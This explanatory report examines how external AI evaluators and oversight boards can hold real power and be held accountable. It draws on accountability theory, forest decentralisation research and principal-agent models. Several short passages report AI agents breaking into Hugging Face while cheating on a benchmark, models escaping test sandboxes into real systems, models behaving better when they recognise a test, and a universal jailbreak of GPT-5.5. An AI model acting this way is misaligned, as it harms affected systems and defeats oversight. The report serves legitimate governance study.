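# How external AI auditors and oversight boards can be given real authority and held accountable for using it

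## What the oversight bodies are and how they can fail

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models, write their own safety policies and largely decide what to train and when to release it. External oversight means people who do not answer to a developer's management examine this work and report on it, or have some say over it. These overseers range from nonprofits that test a model for a few days before its release to company directors who can overrule the chief executive.

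Such oversight can fail in two opposite ways, and fixing one can cause the other. The body may only be able to advise, so the developer can carry on even after the body finds a serious problem. Or it may have power over the developer but use it carelessly or for someone's private benefit, with nobody able to make it explain itself.

### The bodies

An external auditor checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power went into a training run), and evaluation, which measures the properties of models and of the organisations that run them. It defines an audit as a combination of the two that relies on deep access to non-public information. Little existing work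 meets that definition. The closest is probably a May 2026 review by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey on model use.

An evaluator tests models or safeguards and reports what it finds, whether or not there is a standard to judge the findings by. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the testing but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that 20 or more are often necessary.

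People often call evaluators auditors, but the difference matters because an evaluator who reports that a model can help plan an attack has not yet said whether the developer may release it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots of pre-deployment evaluation. Companies tend to say "assessor" or "third-party assessment", which makes the distinction even less clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines such assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. That definition excludes the company's own conduct, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation.

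An embedded evaluator places staff inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and people. Six METR employees now work this way at Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

An incident board investigates accidents or breaches and publishes causes and recommendations, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. In AI, teams formed for a particular incident have done most of this work. For example, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI systems, documented the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, METR published a proposal on what investigators should ask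 and what access they might need.

An advisory council is a group of outsiders whose advice a company or government need not follow. OpenAI set up one, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025. An oversight board is a standing body with some power over a company's decisions. It may sit inside the company, as OpenAI's board of directors does. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), they obtained 20 concessions. One of them, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important, requires the directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters.

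METR has appeared in this report as a reviewer, an embedded evaluator and an investigator. NPR reports one estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, so the people who check a company's claims will often depend on its goodwill for access later.

### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between a power-holder, called the actor, and whoever is entitled to an account from it, called the forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

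To find out whether an arrangement qualifies, one has to establish five things:

- Who answers. Many people have a hand in any decision of a large organisation, and outsiders struggle to single out the responsible one. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.
- To whom. Courts, parliaments, professional peers and the affected public all make possible forums. An actor with several of them faces the problem of many eyes, since each applies its own criteria.
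- For what: its spending, its procedures, or the results.
- By what standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes from the political scientist Johan Olsen the point that somebody has to formulate the standard as well as apply it.
- With what consequence. Bovens counts anything from an uncomfortable appearance on television to a fine or a veto.

External oversight involves two accountability relationships. The developer answers to the auditor, and the auditor has to answer to someone for the quality of the audit. An arrangement may hold one of them accountable but not the other.

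Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, distinguishes forensic accountability, where a tribunal judges conduct against an existing norm, from agent accountability, where a principal demands an account from someone acting on her behalf and decides for herself how to judge it. An audit of a developer is meant to resemble the forensic kind, but the auditor's own accountability to whoever hired it looks more like the agent kind. If the developer hired the auditor, the developer is the principal, and the people who would be harmed by a missed danger have no standing to demand an account from the auditor.

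Waldron and Bovens disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Bovens thinks the possibility of some consequence separates being held to account from volunteering information. Waldron objects that an estate agent owes his client a report even when nobody is thinking of firing him. They are closer than they seem, since Waldron's client can still dismiss the agent if she chooses. For oversight bodies, Bovens's stricter view seems safer, and *The Concept(s) of Accountability* (2016) argues that account-holders without power are not account-holders at all. Waldron's more useful point is that an agent may not tell his principal to find out for herself but must give her the information in a form she can understand, whereas AI evaluators currently have to bargain for the information they need.

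Transparency is different from accountability. Developers often publish a "system card" with test results when they release a model, and anyone may read it, but no particular reader can demand an answer from the developer. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

Independence is a separate property, the absence of ties that would bias the overseer's judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the things evaluators need, and gives holding no equity in the company as an example. Other ties are less obvious. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Independence does not guarantee accountability. An evaluator with a large endowment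 and no ties to anyone could publish careless work for years. An evaluator whose access the developer can cut off at will is highly accountable, but to the company it is meant to assess.

### The powers a body may hold

Oversight bodies differ most in what they are able to do. Six powers cover nearly all the cases:

- To obtain information: documents, models, training records, conversations with staff. A body may hold this by right or only by the developer's leave. At present it is mostly leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".
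- To publish findings, with or without the developer's approval. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, subject to narrow redactions; SecureBio, which works with Anthropic on more limited terms, needs consent.
- To recommend and require a reply. The developer may still refuse, but it has to put its reasons on record.
- To refer a matter to a regulator, a court or a legislature that can act on it.
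- To delay or stop a training run or a release.
- To punish, by fines, dismissal or the loss of a licence.

An oversight body need not hold all of these powers. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and public audit offices can usually expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce anything. They rely on Parliament to press the minister and on the minister to press the agency, which works as long as someone further along the chain is willing to act. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), written when the organisation was itself starting out as an evaluator, similarly concludes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

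A body with formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, may still lack real authority, which is effective control over that decision and also depends on information and resources. A board with the right to block a release has little real authority if it first hears of the release the evening before. Even a well-equipped evaluator can lack information. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and within six hours of expert effort found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across the range of requests they are meant to block. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had only the company's word that the fix worked.

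### Four combinations of power and accountability

Power and accountability vary separately, which gives four cases. None of them is peculiar to AI.

| Power | Accountability | Everyday example | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | An anonymous restaurant reviewer | The restaurant can ignore the review, and nobody can question the reviewer |
| Weak | Strong | An elected tenants' association that may only write to the landlord | Tenants can vote the committee out; the landlord can bin the letter |
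| Strong | Weak | A private club's admissions committee that rejects people without giving reasons | Decisions bind, and bad ones stand |
| Strong | Strong | A food inspector who can close a kitchen but must defend the closure in court | Oversight costs more and moves more slowly, but errors come to light |

Most AI evaluators in 2026 are closer to the first row than they would like. They can publish, within limits, and developers sometimes act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. But the developer chooses whether to respond, and evaluators have no licence that an established body could withdraw for poor work. A weak body can also do harm. Apollo Research lists false confidence and "safety washing", where a company uses an audit for show, among the risks of its own work.

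Giving evaluators more power, the obvious remedy, would make their errors more harmful and increase the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. If a legislature let evaluators block releases, a false alarm would cost a developer months of revenue, and a dangerous model that they failed to catch would be released with official approval. The developer would also have far more reason to cultivate the evaluators or hire their staff. The conditions for capture already exist. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the systems assurance consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the industry during their careers. An overseer in the first row of the table that gains only power would therefore move to the third row, not the fourth.

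Starting with accountability also has risks, which depend largely on whom the oversight body answers to. A rule that the developer must approve the evaluator's team and reports makes the evaluator more accountable but less useful. Answering to a well-chosen body, such as a court, can also weaken evaluators. If the court can make them pay damages for every finding that later proves wrong, they will write cautious reports with few findings. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid both problems by proposing legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practice, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model this second body on the one that supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States.

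Spreading the work over several evaluators guards against the capture of any one of them, but it brings back the problem of many hands, because each can do its job well while some questions go unexamined. OpenAI admitted four organisations in November 2026, each with its own subject. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

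Governments faced the same difficulty long ago when they gave powers to local bodies, so Jesse Ribot's research on decentralisation examines power and accountability together.

### Why 2026, and what counts as evidence

Several incidents made the question pressing within a few months. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered real organisations' systems. Outside testers also had problems. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators handle dangerous systems with lowered safeguards, so they too must answer for their conduct.

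AI companies then promised outside scrutiny, including through a voluntary White House accord, but largely set the terms themselves. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access" for evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under the November agreements, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

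It is hard to tell from AI alone whether such arrangements reduce harm. Mandatory audits of frontier developers have hardly begun; when NPR reported on the field in September, evaluators were still working without a legal mandate. The evidence from AI consists of a handful of cases, most only months old, along with contract terms and statements by people with a stake in how the arrangements are perceived. This evidence can show what access an evaluator had and what it was free to publish, but not yet what would have happened without the evaluator.

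Evidence of that kind has to come from elsewhere. Field experiments can isolate cause and effect by changing how auditors are chosen or paid and comparing the results with an unchanged group, but their setting is far from AI. The history of auditors and inspectors in other industries is longer and messier, and Brundage and colleagues note that strict oversight in those industries often began only after a disaster. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about who knows what and who can pay whom, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

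Some of these mechanisms transfer to AI more easily than others. Fees will presumably tempt AI auditors as they tempt accountants. But evaluators also worry that models recognise a test and behave better during it. Factory managers tidy up before an inspection too, but the factory itself cannot detect the inspector. AI systems also change faster than most things auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas last year's company accounts do not change.

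## Accountable representation and power in research on decentralisation

Decentralisation happens when a central government formally gives powers to lower authorities, such as districts or village councils. At least 60 countries were doing this with some part of their forests, wildlife or water when Ribot (2002) reviewed the results in *Democratic Decentralization of Natural Resources*. Governments and donors expected local authorities to know local needs better and to be easier for local people to hold to account. Jesse Ribot, then a researcher at the World Resources Institute, a Washington think tank, wanted to know which powers governments had actually transferred, and to whom. He mostly studied forests, which villagers need for fuel and grazing and which make money for ministries and merchants.

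### Actors, powers and accountability

*Accountability in Decentralization* (Agrawal and Ribot, 1999) provides the framework for this work, drawing on cases from South Asia and West Africa. It describes any decentralisation by which actors receive power, which powers they receive, and how they are held accountable. Two reforms with the same name can differ completely on all three.

Agrawal and Ribot distinguish the powers to make rules, take decisions, enforce and adjudicate. A village council makes a rule when it bans grazing among young trees, and takes a decision about a particular resource when it sells this year's dead wood to a trader. It enforces the ban when its guard seizes a goat, and adjudicates when it settles the owner's claim that the goat never left her land. A government can transfer any of these powers without the others, so a council that can make rules but not enforce them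 depends on whoever controls the guards.

Accountability can run downward, to the people a decision affects, or upward, to whoever appointed or funds the body. Elections do not determine the direction. Ribot (1999) pointed out in *Accountable representation and power in participatory and decentralized environmental management* that only parties could put up candidates for local office in Senegal, so councillors had to please party headquarters in the capital. Mali was about to admit independent candidates. Ribot therefore counted Mali's forestry reform as decentralisation and Senegal's as "deconcentration", in which the central government works through its own local branches. He calls it privatisation when a government gives powers to companies, charities or other private bodies, even public-spirited ones.

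By 2002 Ribot had added a further test, whether the local authority holds its power securely. It may have a right that the law protects, or a privilege that the ministry can withdraw at will, which makes its holders attentive to the ministry. In its summary of a 2007 article by Ribot, GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, states that conditional and insecure transfers lead to upward accountability. A council can therefore answer to the ministry even where the election rules are excellent.

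### Where the claim comes from

Ribot's best-known claim is that "accountable representation without powers is empty" and that devolving powers without such representation "can be dangerous". By accountable representation he means that people can sanction whoever decides on their behalf. The earliest version of this wording seems to be in the conclusion of his 1999 article in the forestry journal *Unasylva*, published in that year's fourth issue, FAO's *Decentralization and Devolution in Forestry*.

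The summary of the 2002 report uses the stronger wording "is dangerous", though "can be" returns later in the same text. The weaker wording fits his evidence better. He mentions Brazilian civil servants who answered upward to their own administration and still served local people well once the state introduced performance awards.

Ribot (1998), in *Decentralization, Participation, and Accountability in Sahelian Forestry*, had already made this argument without using the slogan. He examined forestry projects and laws in Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal. Central governments had given few powers to the local bodies that represented the population, and they controlled the local bodies that did have powers.

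The World Resources Institute's *Waiting for democracy* (2004) found the same pattern on a larger scale, using cases from a research programme covering 15 countries. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the launch, *Waiting for Democracy*, Ribot said that the local institutions with powers were "upwardly accountable, almost systematically", and that the downwardly accountable ones had no meaningful discretion. The report recommends working with democratic local governments and transferring enough power to give them real discretion.

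Ribot argues that interest groups form around bodies that have the power to make decisions. People have little reason to lobby a council that can only pass messages to the ministry, or to vote out a councillor over a forest he does not control. A powerless body therefore tends to lose whatever accountability it had on paper. This complicates the advice to build accountability first and add power later, because people are unlikely to hold a body accountable until it has power.

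An unaccountable body may make bad decisions, and giving it power also strengthens it at the expense of the local elected council, which loses revenue and standing. Ribot worried that donors who revived half-forgotten chieftaincies as project partners were creating rivals to the local governments they also wanted to encourage.

### What happened in the forests

Kumaon, in the Indian Himalayas, is the framework's most favourable case. Early in the twentieth century the colonial government closed much of the forest to villagers, who protested and set parts of it on fire. The government gave way, and its rules of 1931 let villages elect councils to run community forests. The councils make rules on grazing and cutting, hire guards, fine offenders and sell fodder and firewood. They still need the state's permission to fell trees commercially and its help when someone refuses to pay a fine. The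 councils therefore hold a good part of all four powers, and the people who elect them live beside the forest.

Ribot credits the Kumaon councils with managing forests sustainably for over 70 years. That record alone is weak evidence of good management, since the councils might have received the forests that were easiest to look after. *Decentralization for Cost-Effective Conservation* (Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta, 2009) addresses this by comparing council forests with nearby state forests, allowing for differences in ecology and history. The councils conserved their forests at least as well as the state did and spent far less per hectare. This is probably the best quantitative support for the framework, though it comes from one region with an unusually long tradition of village management.

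Senegal's 1998 forestry code transferred powers over forests to elected rural councils, according to the listing of Ribot's *Authority over Forests* in the World Resources Institute's *Market Access & Institutional Choice* series. The valuable product was charcoal for Dakar and other cities, and the code required merchants to get a council's consent before producing it in that council's forest. But the Forest Service kept setting quotas and allocating them to merchants. Once a merchant had a quota for an area, foresters and other officials pressed the council president to sign, and many presidents did so against the wishes of their villages. These presidents had a veto they did not dare use, which gave them formal authority without real authority, a distinction that economists have also modelled. Ribot's 2002 report describes councillors who felt useless because they had nothing to offer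 their people.

Burkina Faso had the opposite problem. In the Nazinon forest, the state gave control of the woodfuel business to committees whose members mostly had a private interest in it. Ribot found that only one of the four members was a local representative, who had no decisive say, and foresters had to approve the committee's decisions. The committees controlled a public resource but answered to the foresters and the trade, and the surrounding population had little ability to hold them accountable.

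*Recentralizing While Decentralizing* (Ribot, Agrawal and Larson, 2006) covers six countries, including Indonesia, where the central government let districts issue small timber licences in the hope that people with a stake in legal timber would report illegal loggers. District revenue rose, but some districts discovered that they could charge a fee on illegally cut timber and issue papers for it instead of confiscating it, which in effect made it legal. In 2002 the central government took the licensing power back. Officials who expect to lose a source of income soon have a strong incentive to exploit it while they can, so the insecurity of the districts' power may have contributed to the abuse that then justified its withdrawal. The cases do not establish this, since districts were short of money anyway, and Ribot doubts that they treated the forest any worse than the central government had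 with its commercial concessions.

### How ministries kept control

Ribot, Agrawal and Larson found that governments in the six countries they studied kept control mainly by limiting the powers they transferred or by choosing local institutions that answered to the centre. Ministries seldom refused outright to decentralise. The details matter more than the two strategies, because each step tends to look reasonable on its own.

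Central governments most often limited local authority through planning requirements. Under Cameroon's 1994 forestry law, a community that wanted its own forest had to register a committee with a written constitution, map and mark its traditional territory, compare the boundaries with the government's zoning plan, determine which forest was available, write a management plan, and get it approved by the local prefecture and the central government. By 2002, no community had done this without extensive outside help. Laws in Mali and Uganda similarly gave local authorities the right to manage forests but subjected them to plans that central agencies controlled.

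Ministries also kept the money when they transferred duties. Many local authorities received rights to forest uses with no commercial value, or obligations with no budget. In Mongolia, the government handed down responsibility for managing pastures without the funds to do it, which left herders more exposed to natural hazards.

Another device was to present political choices as technical ones. A forest service can write a single management plan that covers both the technical question of how to cut a tree so that it grows back and the political question of who may cut it and keep the proceeds. It can then claim that only foresters are qualified to answer either. Ribot calls such arguments "scientistical". Fifteen years later, Ribot (2017) made much the same complaint in *Choosing Democracy*, describing professional foresters who answer to the central authorities and either do not know local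 priorities or do not consider them important.

Some of the resistance was self-interested, since officials stood to lose bribes and influence. Ribot accepts that some of it reflected genuine worry about standards and stability, though he thinks the worry was often misplaced. Events around Mali's Baye Forest lend his view some support. After waiting years for powers the government had promised, councillors there lost patience and began protecting the forest themselves, although the forestry department maintained that councils lacked the necessary knowledge and ability.

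In a 1998 paper, Ribot traces the habit to colonial rule, when the British and French governed rural Africa through chiefs who answered to the administration. He quotes a 1936 passage in which the anthropologist Lucy Mair praised this system, and observes that the passage would sound like progressive policy today if "participatory development" replaced "Indirect Rule".

### Local elites

Even if a ministry hands real powers to an elected council, the richest family in the district may take over the council. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee examined this possibility in *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (1999). In their model, two parties compete for votes, and a wealthy group offers them campaign money. Some voters know what the parties propose and vote accordingly. Others respond to campaigning, so the parties shift their policies in the donors' favour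 to fund it.

How much the parties favour the wealthy group depends on how many voters are informed, how well the group is organised and how close the election is. None of these factors always favours one level of government over the other. Villagers may know their councillors personally, but their district may have no newspaper and a few landowners who meet every week. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that whether local governments are more prone to capture than national ones depends on the place and the political system. Proximity to voters, on which the case for decentralisation relies heavily, therefore does not guarantee that local governments are less prone to capture.

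Ribot's own cases support them. He lists 11 countries in which elites captured the benefits of decentralisation in some districts. In Cameroon, chiefs and members of management committees colluded to become a new "forestry elite". In Nicaragua, some elected councils sided with residents against mining companies, and the companies never acted on their concessions. But the council of Cuá-Bocay first backed protesters against a logging company and later changed its vote, after payoffs, according to one councillor.

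At the Wilson Center, Asif Shaikh, who ran a development consultancy, added that women, minorities and the poor often do badly under local control, and that outsiders sometimes see long-term and large-scale problems more clearly.

The more convincing of Ribot's two answers is that he never relied on elections alone. He also wants courts that villagers can reach, a free press, public reporting, independent monitors and a central government strong enough to protect excluded groups. Decentralisation in his sense needs a capable central government. This also addresses part of Shaikh's point, because that government can set minimum environmental standards and leave the councils free to decide within them.

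The less convincing answer, reported in CIFOR's *When you decentralize democratize*, is that most failures happened because governments had decentralised too little. That may be true, but if almost no country has decentralised enough, there can't be many successes either, and a defender can always blame a failure on incomplete decentralisation. Ribot partly concedes this when he writes that the hypothesis could be tested in what seem to be few instances. He also acknowledges that researchers usually lack data from before the reforms and cannot separate their effects from those of other policies. The forestry cases are therefore much better evidence of how governments withhold power than of what accountable power achieves. Better evidence on monitoring came from experiments such as Benjamin Olken's on village road projects in Indonesia.

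### Experts whom nobody elects

A more basic objection is that some decisions are better made by people who do not face election. Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, made this case in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996). Elected politicians have short horizons. A government may promise strict regulation and then relax it before an election, and since everyone expects this, nobody believes the promise. The government can make its promise credible by giving the job to an independent agency that it cannot easily overrule, as governments have done with central banks.

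Majone wanted the law to control such agencies by giving each a narrow goal, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting courts review them. He also wanted fellow experts to watch each agency's work. He restricted his argument to problems where good policy can make everyone better off, and thought elected politicians should make decisions that mainly take from some people and give to others.

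Majone's argument depends mainly on this restriction. Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, replied that most regulation produces winners and losers, so the line is much harder to draw than Majone supposed. They added that voters work out what they want partly by watching parties argue, and expert agencies do not provide that debate. The foresters illustrate the first problem. They had expert knowledge and independence from local voters, and they used the technical parts of forestry to decide who would profit from it.

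Even so, Majone's argument still holds for questions that really are technical, and Ribot's minimum standards allow for it. Unelected bodies with binding powers are also too common to dismiss as anomalies. Pasquino (2024), a political theorist, thinks that most European systems already contain such a body, and that making sense of it still requires a new theory of government. In AI, experts should judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but a biologist's vote should count no more than anyone else's on how much of that risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. A body that blocks or permits a release decides both questions at once, so Majone's argument applies only to the technical part of its job.

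### When the people affected cannot vote

Ribot prefers elected local government wherever it is possible, but he also lists ways to hold unelected bodies to account, including lawsuits, independent monitoring, performance contracts, lobbying and, in extreme cases, threats of unrest. These methods work only if someone is able to use them. Three works of political theory deal with cases in which the people affected are scattered or weak.

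In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold a decision-maker to account. On the participation model, it is the people affected by the decision. On the delegation model, it is whoever entrusted the decision-maker with power. The models can conflict. If the World Bank pays for a dam, the member governments that fund the bank may be pleased while farmers in the valley lose their land. Better reporting to those governments would make the bank more accountable on the delegation model but would not help the farmers.

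Since no world electorate exists, Grant and Keohane look for other ways to restrain power: supervision by superiors or member states, control of budgets, legal action, markets, criticism from peers and damage to reputation. Most of these are of little use to the farmers, who do not control the bank's budget and cannot take their business elsewhere.

In *Accountability in an Unequal World*, Rubenstein (2007) uses the term surrogate accountability for cases where a third party sanctions a power-holder on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. Suppose workers in a garment factory would lose their jobs if they complained, and shoppers abroad boycott the brand on their behalf until conditions improve. The weakness is that the workers did not choose the shoppers and cannot dismiss them. If the boycott closes the factory, the workers lose their jobs and the shoppers may never hear of it.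 Rubenstein therefore treats surrogate accountability as second-best, worth having where ordinary accountability is out of reach. It also leaves open who holds the surrogate accountable.

Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, examines the duties of informal political representatives, who speak for a group without having won an election. In Salkin's account, someone becomes a representative when an audience, such as journalists or politicians, treats her as the group's voice, whether or not she wanted the role. What she says then affects how that audience treats the group, and this influence gives her duties. She should consult the people she speaks for, tell them what she is doing and take their criticism seriously. These duties are more demanding when the group is oppressed or has no other voice. Nobody can vote her out for neglecting them, so they remain moral duties unless an institution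 enforces them, but a surrogate's critics can still use them as a standard for judging it.

### One AI evaluator

METR's embedded team at Anthropic can be set beside a Kumaon forest council.

| | Kumaon forest council | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the power | Councillors whom villagers elect | Employees of a private nonprofit |
| Making rules | Sets rules on grazing and cutting | Can propose standards; cannot bind Anthropic |
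| Taking decisions | Decides what to sell and when villagers may cut | Decides what to publish, subject to narrow redactions |
| Enforcing | Hires guards and fines offenders | None |
| Adjudicating | Hears disputes over its rules | Judges whether Anthropic's claims hold up, with no binding effect |
| Where the powers come from | State rules dating from 1931 | Anthropic's consent |
| Who can impose a consequence | Villagers, at the next election | Anthropic, by ending access; METR's donors and board |

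METR's power is mostly to inspect and to report what it finds. That is more than Senegal's councillors had in practice, since METR can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes. But its access is a privilege in Ribot's sense, which Anthropic can withdraw, so METR has reason to please Anthropic, just as a council has reason to please a ministry that can take away its powers. The remedy that follows from the forestry research is to make access a right, which requires a law or at least a contract that the developer cannot end on its own.

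Under the delegation model, METR answers to its donors and to the company that gives it access. Under the participation model, it would answer to the people Anthropic's models could harm, none of whom can impose anything on it. METR cannot itself penalise Anthropic, so it is at most part of a surrogate arrangement, supplying information that legislators, customers or courts might act on. By Salkin's argument, METR probably also acquires some duty to find out what the public cares about, because reporters treat it as a voice for the public when they ask its staff how worried the public should be.

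Ribot's own advice on nonprofits is stricter. He would let them advise elected bodies or work as their agents, but would not entrust them with public decisions. In Mali, Bolivia and parts of India, forest user groups had to present themselves to the elected authority, which recognised them and allocated their powers. The groups were therefore accountable to the elected authority, which was accountable to voters. A public regulator could similarly recognise an AI evaluator, allocate its powers and hold it accountable. The evaluator would then get any power to stop a release through people whom voters can remove.

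The analogy fails because nobody can list the equivalent voters for a frontier model. A Kumaon council has a list of households, who all live near the same forest. A frontier model may affect its users, people whose jobs it changes, victims of an attack planned with its help, and people not yet born. They live under different governments, many do not know that the model concerns them, and their interests conflict. A patient hoping for a new drug may want the model released this month, while someone who lives near a laboratory may want it held back. Giving a few members of the public seats on an oversight body does not settle whom they represent. A national legislature can represent some of the people affected, but it answers only to its own citizens.

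Villagers can also check their council's work more directly than the public can check an AI evaluator's. They walk past the forest and can see whether someone has cut down the oaks, so they don't have to rely on the council's reports. People outside Anthropic learn about its unreleased models from Anthropic and from the evaluators it gives access to. Even if they could vote METR out, they would have to judge its work largely from what METR and Anthropic chose to tell them.

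## Formal models of overseers who lack information or can be bought

Senegal's council presidents had a veto they did not dare to use. An overseer may also leave a power unused because it knows too little to use it well, or because it gains more by keeping quiet. Economists have modelled both failures, and two political scientists have modelled what happens if every overseer must also be overseen. The results depend on assumptions, several of which fit AI companies poorly.

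### A board that knows less than the company

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who looks for projects on her behalf. Its first example is a board of directors and its management. Several possible projects all look alike at the start. Each would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. At least one would be so bad that neither wants to choose blindly.

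The model then runs in four steps:

1. A contract gives the superior formal authority over the choice.
2. Both investigate. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; the subordinate does so with probability e. A higher probability costs more effort.
3. The subordinate, if informed, recommends his favourite project.
4. The superior decides. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, she approves his recommendation, because his favourite is on average worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster.

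The subordinate therefore effectively decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

For example, if a board that can stop a release has E = 0.1 and the company has e = 0.9, the company effectively decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, even though the board always has formal authority. If the board hires technical staff and raises E to 0.6, the company's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

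In 9% of cases before the change, and 4% after it, neither the company nor the board is informed. Aghion and Tirole assume that no project then goes ahead, which fits a company that needs the board's approval. But if the board can only object, a release goes ahead unless the board stops it. Before the change, the company's plan would then stand 90% of the time, including the 9% in which the company did not understand its own model either. Requiring the board's approval is therefore safer than giving the same board a veto.

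The example keeps e fixed, but the subordinate adjusts his effort to the superior's. His expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e),

where b is his benefit from his own favourite project, β is the fraction of it he gets on average when the superior picks hers, and g(e) is the cost of his effort. Learning more pays off only through the middle term, which shrinks as E rises. If g(e) = be²/2, for instance, his best choice is e = 1 − E. A board that raises E to 0.6 then faces a company that has cut its own effort to 0.4.

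| | E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | E = 0.6, e = 0.9 | E = 0.6, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board decides | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| The company effectively decides | 81% | 36% | 16% |
| Nobody is informed | 9% | 4% | 24% |

The company has lost even more control, but ignorance is now more common than at the start. The superior has lost what Aghion and Tirole call initiative, and avoiding this loss is their main reason why she might choose to delegate a decision.

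This result probably matters less for safety audits than for business strategy. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. In those models, more checking improves behaviour. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own security policy is monitoring, but a board that has to decide what to do about a capability no policy mentions is closer to the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Even then, the result may matter less because developers have commercial reasons to study their AI systems, whoever makes the final decision.

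### Refusing by default, and being kept in the dark

In this model, an uninformed superior prefers the subordinate's favourite project to doing nothing, so she always approves what he proposes and her formal authority seems nearly worthless. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole change the example so that one of the plausible projects would harm her. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. She can therefore use her authority to get the information she most needs, even if she has learned nothing on her own.

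For AI, this footnote may be more useful than the main result. A board with E = 0.1 that blocks a release until the company demonstrates its safety has much more real authority than 10%. But the company must be able to provide that proof, which is doubtful for many questions about AI models, and the board must be willing to delay the company's revenue. If the company expects the board to give in on the last day, it has no reason to produce the proof.

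A superior's formal authority can also make the subordinate less candid. Suppose he knows something that would make her investigation easier. Telling her raises E, so he gets βb more often and the chance of getting his own way, worth eb, less often. He gains by telling her only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, a company would gain by telling the board only if the board's preferred decision gave it more than 90% of the benefit of its own preferred decision. In the basic model, a subordinate who makes the final decision himself never loses by informing his superior, since she cannot use the information against him.

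An outside evaluator without a veto might therefore hear more from engineers than a board that can stop their project. This is a drawback of letting evaluators block releases. The usual remedy is to also give them a right to documents and interviews, so that they do not depend on the company's willingness to share.

Aghion and Tirole list other circumstances that move real authority to the subordinate. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each and approves more of their proposals unexamined. Urgency has the same effect, because each day she spends checking loses a day's profit. They mention company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives and can then do little except accept it. They also suggest, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate with a self-serving project may want to submit it late, although lateness might make the superior suspicious.

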